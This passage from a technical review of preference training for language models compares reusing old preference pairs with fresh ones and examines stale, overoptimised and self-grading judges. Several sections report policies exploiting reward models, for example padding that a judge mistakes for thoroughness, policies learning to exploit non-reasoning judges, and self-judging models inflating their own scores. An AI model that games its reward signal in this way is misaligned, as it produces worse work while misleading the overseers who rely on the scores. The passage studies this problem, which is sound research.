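Old labels may still be useful despite the problems described so far, because a model that trains only on the newest preferences may lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for learning a series of preference tasks that relies partly on old labels to reduce this forgetting.

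COPR keeps about 1% of the data from earlier tasks and mixes them into the training data for each new one. For task $k$, it works out a target from the policy that finished the previous task:

$$\pi_k^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{a(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The score $a(y)$ depends only on the response's rank. With two responses, the preferred one gets +½ and the rejected one gets −½. The method compares probabilities only among the stored responses to a prompt, so the hard-to-compute factor $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO. Training moves the policy towards the new target on new prompts and keeps it close to the original task's target on replayed prompts.

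Zhang and colleagues tested this on two series of tasks. In the first, the model learned from Anthropic's dialogue pairs, then from comparisons of Reddit summaries, then from a task of writing positive film reviews. In the second, it learned from questions and answers on 18 subjects, from baking to physics, divided into three parts. COPR outperformed existing continual learning methods on both series.

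The later tasks don't contradict the earlier ones in either series. Learning to write positive film reviews doesn't change what counts as a good summary of a Reddit post, so the replayed labels are old but still correct. The results are good evidence for keeping such labels, but they aren't evidence about labels that a current judge would reverse.

The formula suggests that replaying outdated labels would preserve the old preference, through the same mechanism that prevents forgetting. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the first task prefers A to B, and the second prefers B to A. The first target raises A's log-probability relative to B's by 10. The second target lowers it by 10 from there, which only brings the model back to where it started. Any replayed copy of the old label has the first target, so it pushes the model away from the current judge's preference.

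In ordinary DPO, replaying a little old data does much less damage. If a developer added 1% of an equally large old batch to the new labels in the first example, the target would move only from −8.5 to −8.2, whereas reusing the whole batch at full weight would move it to +2.0. A small sample of old data can therefore guard against forgetting without moving the target much, even if some of its labels are out of date.

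In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that methods for updating a model's preferences must reweight old preferences that compete with one another, because not all of them are equally worth keeping. NS-DPO weights labels by date alone, so it discounts a label that favours a correct proof over a faulty one as quickly as a label that reflects a superseded house style, even though the proof label will stay correct. A developer who can tell the two apart, by topic or by the rule each label depended on, could keep the first at full weight and rescore only the second.

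## Experiments in which fixed or mixed data match fresh data

In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, stored responses with perfect labels did worse than fresh ones, but those stored responses resembled the starting model's own. Public datasets also contain answers from models that write much better than a weak policy does, and such data can give better results than fresh responses.

### Old responses with new labels

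Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared relabelled old responses with freshly generated ones. For the old data, they took pairs from UltraFeedback and replaced GPT-4's labels with those of PairRM, a reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters. For the fresh data, the model being trained generated two responses to each of the same prompts, and PairRM labelled these too. They trained each model with DPO for two rounds of about 61,000 pairs, and each round used either old or fresh data. Fresh responses for the second round came from the model produced by the first.

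The experiments used three models. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RLHF. Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Old | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Old, then old | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
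| Old, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Fresh, then old | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

*AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length, from Sun and colleagues.*

Llama 3 gained three times as much from fresh pairs as from old ones in the first round, and a second round of old pairs added almost nothing. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from old pairs as from fresh ones in the first round. After training on old pairs, it gained another 12.5 points from fresh pairs but only 3 from more old pairs. Zephyr scored lower after two rounds of fresh pairs than after one round of old pairs. Phi-2 barely improved with any of the data, and its differences are too small to be strong evidence.

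PairRM judged both the old and the fresh pairs, but the answers in them were selected differently. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, and the standard version pairs the one GPT-4 rated highest with one of the other three at random. GPT-4's ratings therefore still influenced the old pairs after PairRM relabelled them. Each fresh pair was two samples from one model, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues paired the best and worst of several. Zephyr might have learned more from fresh pairs chosen that way.

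### Are there two stages of training?

Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model has learned little about the judge's preferences and benefits most from varied responses. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes fairly good responses and benefits most from high-quality ones. On this account, Llama 3 was in the later stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the earlier one, and Zephyr moved from one to the other during its round of training on old data.

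To test this, they had Llama 3 write a third set of pairs for Zephyr, again labeled by PairRM. GPT-4-turbo preferred Llama 3's responses to UltraFeedback's preferred responses about 59% of the time. But the two responses in each pair were more alike than those in UltraFeedback's pairs, measured by the difference between the log-probabilities a model gave them.

| Who wrote the pairs | Gain for the starting Zephyr | Gain after a round on old pairs |
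|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's models | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3 | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

*Change in Zephyr's win rate, in percentage points, from Sun and colleagues.*

Llama 3's responses, like UltraFeedback's, came from a model other than Zephyr, but in the first round they helped Zephyr about as much as its own responses did. A mismatch between the responses and the model being trained therefore can't explain why the fresh pairs did poorly in that round. In the second round, Zephyr's own responses beat Llama 3's by 4 points, so which model wrote the responses may matter more once the model being trained has improved.

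Difference in log-probability is a questionable measure of variety because it depends heavily on the lengths of the two responses and describes the contrast within a pair, not the range of responses across a dataset. The starting Zephyr model may have benefited from the large quality gap between UltraFeedback's responses, as in delta learning. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that gap from the effect of the number of models that generated the data.

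Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing between old and fresh data. The current model writes two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and the judge that will label new responses compares each of them with each of the two stored responses. If the fresh responses win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on fresh data, and otherwise on old data. The test takes about 3% of the computation of one pass over the dataset.

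| Model | At the start | After a round on old pairs | After a round on fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Zephyr 7B | 40% | 66% | 58% |
| Phi-2 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35% | 47% | 38% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22% | 26% | 24% |

*Share of comparisons that the current model's responses won, from Sun and colleagues. (The paper defines this score as the share won by the old responses, but its algorithm and its reading of the scores require the reverse.)*

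Sun and colleagues assigned the first three models to stages after seeing which data had helped each model more, so the stages were bound to match those results. The test is a separate measurement, so it could have disagreed with the results, but it matched them in eight of the nine cases for those models. The exception was Zephyr after a round on fresh data, when the fresh responses won 58% of comparisons but the old pairs produced the larger gain. They attribute this to the poor quality of the fresh responses, which won only 46% of the time with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, but they changed the judge after the result was known.

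In later experiments with Qwen and Pythia, the test was right in all six cases. These were genuine predictions, but all six favored old data, so a developer who simply used old data for weak models would have done as well. With another preference loss, SLiC-HF, the test was right in eight of nine cases for the original three models. In the ninth, Llama 3's win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when it trained on the fresh data that the test favored.

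Earlier work independently supports the difference between weak and strong models. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *WPO* that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning did slightly better when trained on UltraFeedback's responses than on its own, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better when trained on its own. They suggest that the Mistral model's samples were poor and that training led it to imitate them.

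Answer quality alone doesn't explain the results either, so the simpler rule of training on whichever source has better answers would fail here. Llama 3's answers were better than UltraFeedback's but helped the starting Zephyr less than half as much.

### A different loss for the same responses

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, found that online training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times that of offline training, depending on the loss. They then closed the gap by changing the loss but not the offline data.

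The idea comes from prospect theory, a model of how people make decisions under uncertainty. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. Liu and colleagues argue that a model should learn from responses in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be, and that online sampling comes closer to this than a fixed dataset does. They assume that distortions found in choices about money also apply to generated text and acknowledge that this may not hold, though the method can still work if the assumption is wrong.

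It makes two changes to the loss:

1. **Reference updates.** Every $k$ updates, training copies the policy's weights into the reference model just before the policy changes. With $k=1$, the reference is always one update behind.
2. **Token clipping.** Before computing the loss, training limits each token's probability ratio between policy and reference to the range from 0.22 to 4.48. A token outside that range contributes nothing to the gradient.

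Most of the improvement came from the reference updates, but closing the gap fully also required clipping. A recent reference keeps the gradient weight on every pair near one half, so the policy keeps learning from nearly solved pairs that would get little weight in ordinary DPO. But the loss no longer keeps the policy near the starting model, the danger Kim and colleagues warned of. In a mathematics experiment with a smaller model, training collapsed at $k=1$ but worked at values from 12 to 24.

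Some of the online advantage may have come from the moving reference and not from fresh responses, because the online runs reset their reference every 1,024 prompts, while the ordinary offline runs kept the starting model as the reference throughout. An earlier method that copies the policy into the reference after an update did much worse on the same data, so the timing of the updates also mattered.

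"Online" in this study also means refreshing the responses about every 32 updates. Liu and colleagues found that refreshing at every update was slower and gave worse results.

### Who wrote the offline responses

The offline responses in the main experiment came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model being trained, and ArmoRM labelled both the offline and online responses. The offline data were therefore on-policy at the first update and had only about 300 updates to go out of date. The main result shows that one batch of a model's own responses can be as useful as a series of refreshed batches, but it does not cover old responses from other models.

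Further experiments do cover other models' responses.

| Model trained | Who wrote the offline responses | Offline DPO | Offline DPO with the changes | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | 18.6 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | 48.6 | 56.3 | 66.5 |

*AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length, from Liu and colleagues.*

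Llama 3 did not have to be trained on its own responses, and Gemma 2 27B could learn as much from a smaller Gemma model's responses as from its own. But when Gemma 2 27B was trained on Llama 3's responses, it stayed 10 points behind online training. This case most resembles reusing an old dataset, because the responses came from a weaker model of a different family. Either the lower quality or the mismatch could explain the gap. Even with Gemma's responses, online DPO and the modified offline version matched only after the correction for length. Without it, online DPO won 74% of comparisons and the modified offline version won 61%.

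Liu and colleagues say that the method needs data that are fairly likely under the starting model. They divided the pairs into quarters by average token log-probability. Training on the least likely quarter, with averages from −1.03 to −0.36, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 36% to 70%, so even the least likely responses were still fairly likely under the model. A response with a typical token probability of 10% would be far outside the range they tested.

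In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) found that the effect of another model's responses depends on the model being trained. They used ordinary DPO and UltraFeedback's prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from a single source and used ArmoRM to select the best and worst as a pair.

| Who wrote the responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.6 | 14.2 |
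| The model being trained | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral, labelled by ArmoRM | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma and Mistral, with Gemma always preferred | 13.3 | 10.3 |

*AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length, from Huang and Goyal. In the last two rows, each pair has one response from each source.*

On one benchmark, Llama 3.2 scored slightly higher when trained on Gemma's responses than on its own, while Llama 2 scored much lower. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.2 did better with its own responses, scoring 18.9 compared with 15.9 for Gemma's.

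The last two rows differ only in their labels, so they isolate the effect of rescoring. ArmoRM preferred the Mistral response in about 30% of the pairs. Using its labels raised Llama 3.2's score by almost 10 points and Llama 2's by less than 1, but both models still scored below the versions trained on their own responses. When Geng and colleagues similarly relabeled pairs from two Qwen models, the new labels brought no overall benefit. The value of rescoring therefore depends heavily on how good the original labels are.

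Huang and Goyal suggest that a preference pair is more useful for training when the gap in reward is large compared with the other differences between the responses. Their measure divides a scaled reward gap by the sum of the number of token edits between the responses and the difference in their log-probabilities. Across training sets, this measure had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. A developer can use it to choose better pairs from existing responses without generating new ones.

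### Giving likely responses more weight

Reweighting is another way to get more out of stored pairs. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), proposed by Zhou and colleagues, gives more weight to a pair if the current policy would be likely to write both of its responses.

They derive the weights from a thought experiment. Imagine sampling pairs from the current policy forever and keeping only those that happen to appear in the dataset, which supplies their labels. A stored pair would then turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. WPO multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a substitute for this product, $w(y_w)\,w(y_l)$, where

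$$w(y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy, so the policy's own responses get weights near 1 even when it spreads probability over many tokens. Training recomputes the weights as the policy changes but doesn't backpropagate through them.

Dividing by the response length $|y|$ makes the weights usable, but they then reflect less closely how likely the policy is to generate each response. Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each, with average token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The policy is about $10^{60}$ times more likely to generate the first, but WPO gives it only four times the weight if the denominators are the same.

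*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also objects that WPO's weight uses the current policy's probability without dividing it by that of the policy that wrote the response. A proper correction would include this division because the dataset already contains more of what that policy tends to write. The paper therefore calls the weight a reasonable heuristic, but WPO still consistently improved on DPO in the paper's experiments.

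The original tests used UltraFeedback with its stored labels and averaged five runs per result.

| Training data | Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| UltraFeedback's pairs | DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| UltraFeedback's pairs | WPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| Own responses and GPT-4-turbo's | DPO | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Own responses and GPT-4-turbo's | WPO | 42.0 | 45.8 |

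*AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length, from Zhou and colleagues.*

Weighting UltraFeedback's pairs added 3.8 points for Mistral and 5.6 for Llama 3 without changing any responses or labels. This suggests some of the harm from old pairs comes from learning too much from responses the policy would rarely write. But weighting can't supply better responses than those in the dataset, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge it doesn't fully close the gap with on-policy training.

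They also tried weighting by only one response in each pair. Using the likelihood of the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while using that of the preferred response usually did worse than plain DPO. So it seems more important for the rejected response to resemble what the policy writes. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that useful pairs included at least one response from near the starting model. A developer could therefore keep good preferred responses from elsewhere and regenerate only the rejected ones, although *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that this makes DPO behave much like imitation.

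### Mixing old and fresh pairs

A developer can also combine both sources. For the mixed data in the table above, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-turbo added a sixth and then scored all six. The large gain over UltraFeedback's pairs can't all be due to mixing, because the model scoring the responses changed too, and GPT-4-turbo also wrote AlpacaEval's baseline answers.

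Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, ran a more controlled test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback's responses, on responses from the starting model, or on an equal mixture. One large reward model labelled all the preference pairs, and every run used the same number of pairs. They repeated the test with HelpSteer2.

| Training data | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Llama, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
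|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5 | 24.4 | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Old | 14.2 | 27.9 | 14.7 | 24.8 |
| Fresh | 15.2 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.1 |
| Half old, half fresh | 20.6 | 29.4 | 21.1 | 29.1 |

*AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length, from Li and Khashabi.*

Models trained on old pairs scored within a point of those trained on fresh pairs every time, and models trained on the mixture always scored higher than either. The mixture also beat HyPO, the method by Song and colleagues that uses fresh samples only to compute the KL penalty. The paper's summary gives an average improvement of 6 points over training on one source, but that figure matches only the Tülu results, and the average across both models is about 4.5.

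The fresh responses here came from the starting model and weren't regenerated during training, so the test doesn't compare old data with online training. The results also differ from those of Sun and colleagues, who found that Llama 3 gained 9.5 points from its own responses and 3.1 from UltraFeedback's. Li and Khashabi found gains of 2.9 and 3.5 for Llama 3.1, a very similar model. The studies used different reward models, training settings and versions of Llama, and such choices may affect the value of fresh pairs as much as the model's general ability does.

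The averages also hide differences between tasks. For Llama, fresh pairs gave win rates 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi conclude that fresh data suit tasks with objective answers, and the mathematics results from Lanchantin and colleagues are consistent with this. However, AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each of these task categories is small.

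The mixture might work because it contains more varied responses. Li and Khashabi tried to get the same variety from Llama alone, by sampling more randomly or asking it for a different answer each time. The responses became more varied but also lower in quality, so the results were worse than with the mixture.

The mixture worked better still when the researchers kept only the 40% of old UltraFeedback pairs with the highest total reward and combined them with the same number of fresh pairs. When they trained on filtered old pairs alone, choosing pairs by reward usually worked better than choosing them by likelihood under the starting model. Liu and colleagues found that choosing by likelihood worked well, but their responses came from one capable model at a time. UltraFeedback's responses come from models ranging from GPT-4 to weak 7-billion-parameter models, so they probably vary much more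 in quality.

Developers also use mixed data in practice. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes preference data that combines responses from the Tülu models with responses from other instruction-tuned models. Li and Khashabi list the paper among the studies in which on-policy data brought little or no gain.

### Fixed pairs for a research agent

Fresh data cost more when the model is an agent that must search the web before answering. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimate that 50 updates of online GRPO for an 8-billion-parameter research agent cost about $350 in search fees, and that each update took 20 to 30 minutes. They trained their own agent, OffSeeker, without online reinforcement learning.

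OffSeeker began with supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 records of successful research. The fine-tuned model then attempted each new task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. The researchers paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which produced about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp (Chinese) | BrowseComp (English) | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
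|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker before DPO | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker after DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B, trained online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

*Percentage of research questions answered correctly. HLE is the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam.*

DPO improved every score, and OffSeeker beat WebExplorer on three of the six benchmarks. This shows that offline training can produce a competitive agent, though online training might still have helped. The two agents had different training data, and the researchers did not continue training OffSeeker online to compare the gains. Among the other systems they list, online training raised the Chinese BrowseComp score of a larger agent, WebSailor-v2, from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive-9B's score fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

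The reported search cost of zero also leaves out the searches OffSeeker made while generating its pairs. Offline training lets a developer run those searches once and reuse the results. But the pairs came from the model that was about to train on them, so this is not a case of learning from old data either.

### What "fixed" meant in each case

| Fixed responses | Labels | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
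| One batch from the starting model | current judge | Liu and colleagues (main test) | matched online training with a changed loss |
| One batch from the starting model | current judge | OffSeeker | improved on SFT; no matched online run |
| Another recent model's responses | current judge | Liu and colleagues (further tests); Huang and Goyal | matched or beat fresh data in some pairings and fell well short in others |
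| An existing public dataset | current judge | Sun and colleagues; Li and Khashabi | better for weak models, equal or worse for stronger ones; best in combination with fresh data |
| An existing public dataset | original judge | Zhou and colleagues (WPO) | improved by weighting; slightly better than fresh data for Mistral, worse for Llama 3 |

*The experiments sorted by the source of their responses and labels.*

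The tests that used the starting model's own responses support generating data once instead of repeatedly, but not reusing a dataset from years ago. The best evidence for reuse comes from UltraFeedback, and in most of those tests a current judge had relabelled the pairs. For Zephyr, rescoring good responses from other models worked better at first than having Zephyr generate new, poorer ones, but fresh responses became more useful as soon as Zephyr had learned from the old pairs.

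None of the models trained on UltraFeedback's responses had more than 8 billion parameters, and some of those responses came from GPT-4. The dataset has no comparable source of stronger answers for a model that already writes better than all the models that produced its responses. In the closest test of that case, Gemma 2 27B learned from Llama 3 8B's responses and finished 10 points behind online training, even with the modified loss.

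## Whether the judge itself goes out of date in repeated training

A developer may keep generating new responses without updating the judge. A frozen judge can become unreliable even if people's preferences don't change, because it was trained on an earlier model's answers and now scores answers unlike those.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. On responses like those the reward model was trained on, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a response that scores 3 points above average is truly 2.4 points better on average. On unfamiliar responses, the error might have a standard deviation of 2, and a response with the same score would be only 0.6 points better on average.

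Training favours high scores, so it selects for responses the judge overrates as well as for good ones. In this example true quality still rises, but slowly. It falls when the features that wrongly raise the score also make a response worse, such as padding that the judge scores as thoroughness. Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed such a fall after quality peaked.

More comparisons between old responses can't fully solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama explain why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, so training fits it to the responses in the dataset at the expense of others. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that fit best on the starting model's responses and $\theta^*$ those that fit best on the current policy's. Then

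$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}$ is the reward model's average loss on comparisons between responses from the current policy, $\pi_i$. In general, the two sides are equal only at the first update, and the gap remains even with unlimited old comparisons. A reward model that could represent human preferences exactly would escape this argument, but with limited data it would still make mistakes on unfamiliar text.

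The proxies in the DeepMind experiments lost accuracy as the policy moved away from the original data, and online DPO inherits its reward model's errors. But a fixed judge doesn't always deteriorate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 samples from a small Qwen model, its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, so it did not over-reward the policy on average. This was a favourable case because the run was short and each answer was either right or wrong.

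The type of judge matters too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares fixed judges that reason before giving a verdict with fixed judges that don't. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also scored better with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, improving slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Since gpt-oss-120b is also a language model, the sudden improvement could partly reflect a writing style that both judges score highly.

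### Pooling, sampling or discarding earlier comparisons

When a reward model has gone out of date, the obvious remedy is to collect comparisons between the current policy's responses and train a new one. The developer then has to decide what to do with the old comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the options by repeating three steps for four rounds:

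1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picks the better one.
2. A much smaller reward model learns from these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds.
3. The policy trains against the reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

| Choice | Options | Results in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | newest only, an equal sample from every round, or all pooled | pooling was best; sampling was slightly better than newest only |
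| Reward models | the latest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged weights | the average score and averaged weights did about as well as the latest alone |
| Where the policy starts | the SFT model, the latest policy, or a blend of its previous starting and finishing points | the SFT model was the most robust |

*The choices that Wolf and colleagues tested, with reward models of 70 million parameters.*

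In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive in that range regardless of how the researchers combined the comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from the SFT model. Pooling the comparisons was already the best option in the second round, and its advantage was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

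Pooling gave the last reward model 4,000 comparisons, while the other two methods gave it 1,000. Its success shows that adding old comparisons helps, but not that they are as useful as new ones. The sampled dataset is a fairer test because its size stayed the same. By the fourth round, only about a quarter of its comparisons were new, yet it did slightly better than a dataset of entirely new ones. Bai and colleagues had found that a mixture of old and new comparisons beat the same number of old ones.

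Restarting the policy probably makes the old comparisons more useful. A policy that restarts from the SFT model first writes responses like those in the earliest comparisons, then moves towards the newer ones, so the reward model has to be accurate throughout training. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons could misjudge the early responses. The experiment also used the same gold model in every round, so none of the old labels were outdated. If users' preferences had changed between rounds, pooling the comparisons would have mixed two standards, as in the earlier example with A and B.

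Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's responses becoming less varied. Blending the policy's previous starting and finishing points steadily improved results but didn't fix the worst runs.

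Iterative DPO usually continues from the latest policy, so a bad judge in an early round could also do lasting harm there. However, these runs used PPO with a very weak KL penalty, and each round lasted a fixed number of steps, even if the policy had already passed its peak. A developer who stopped earlier would run less risk. The models were also tiny; the policy had only 410 million parameters. When the researchers increased the reward models from 70 to 160 million parameters, taking the average or lowest score from all rounds worked almost as well as pooling the data, so the best way to use old data may depend on scale.

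This process isn't guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of *performative stability*, which here means that a reward model stays the same when a developer trains a policy against it and then retrains the reward model on that policy's responses. Repeated retraining leads to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in what the policy writes. PPO doesn't meet that condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

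### Reweighting comparisons without new labels

New comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to update the reward model using only the old ones. Each comparison gets more weight if the current policy $\pi_i$ is more likely to write its two responses than the starting model $\pi_1$ was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

With these weights, the average loss on the old comparisons equals the loss on comparisons between the current policy's responses. With enough data, a developer could then find the reward model that best suits the current policy without collecting new labels. However, the theorem's error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, which can be extremely large for long responses.

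In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units, standard PPO stalled, while a policy whose reward model was retrained with these weights came close to the optimum in three stages.

For language models, the researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples. Each time, they also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy. A gold model labelled the training comparisons and evaluated the final policies.

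| Model and task | DPO | RL with a fixed reward model | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, short chat answers | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat answers | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

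*Win rates against reference answers, from Ackermann and colleagues. Only the first row averages several runs. The 6.9B model used GRPO and the others PPO.*

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, a third retraining raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fourth added only 0.5 points. Two retrainings lengthened a run from about 9 to 11 hours.

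It is less clear that the weights caused these gains. Raw weights vary too much to use, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 and capped the largest. A comparison whose two responses had together become $e^{100}$ times less likely would still get a weight of about 0.9, and no comparison could get more than about 1.002. The retrained reward models therefore learned from almost equally weighted data.

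Moving the reference accounts for much of the improvement. In single runs with Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with a moving reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. None of the tests retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have been a useful control. A retrained model may make different mistakes from the old one even when it learns from the same data, and the policy can't keep exploiting a mistake that has disappeared.

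More frequent retraining didn't help either. Retraining every 100,000 samples gave better final results than retraining every 50,000 or 25,000. The researchers suspect this is because each retraining also resets PPO's value function, which predicts how much reward to expect and needs time to become accurate again.

The method requires the probability of each old response under the model that wrote it. A developer that keeps its earlier checkpoints can calculate this, but doing so is usually impossible for a public dataset with responses from many closed models.

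### Models that judge themselves

Another way to keep the judge current is to use the policy itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times on a five-point scale. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for DPO, and the trained model repeated the process, so both the responses and the judge were new in every round.

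| | After fine-tuning | After one round of DPO | After two rounds of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of an answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

*Results from Yuan and colleagues. The win rates are not corrected for length.*

The model became a slightly better judge even though the new pairs contained no grading examples. But the test used human-written responses, so it doesn't show whether the judge became more accurate on the model's own, increasingly long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may have contributed to the win rates. Raters in a small blind test also preferred the later models, but those raters were the researchers themselves.

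Later work found that the gains soon stop. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 model graded its own answers, and its length-corrected win rate reached 21.8% in the second round but fell to 16.9% in the third. The researchers used the same prompts each time and suspect that new ones would have reduced the drop.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to keep the judge from going out of date by training it as well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct grades each response several times, then compares pairs of its own judgments and picks the more accurate one. These choices form preference pairs for training it as a judge. After four rounds, its length-corrected win rate had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for a version without judge training.

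The judge also gave higher scores as training went on. Its average score for answers from the starting model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, and better answers can't explain the increase because the starting model hadn't changed. When two judgments gave different scores, the model picked the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, and training on these choices taught it to score even higher. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds.

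Inflation that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking within a round. But scores on this scale can't exceed 5, so good and excellent answers end up nearly tied. Inflation also makes scores from different rounds incomparable. If a developer kept an old response with its old score and paired it with a new response scored by the inflated judge, the new one could win without being better, so the same judge needs to score both.

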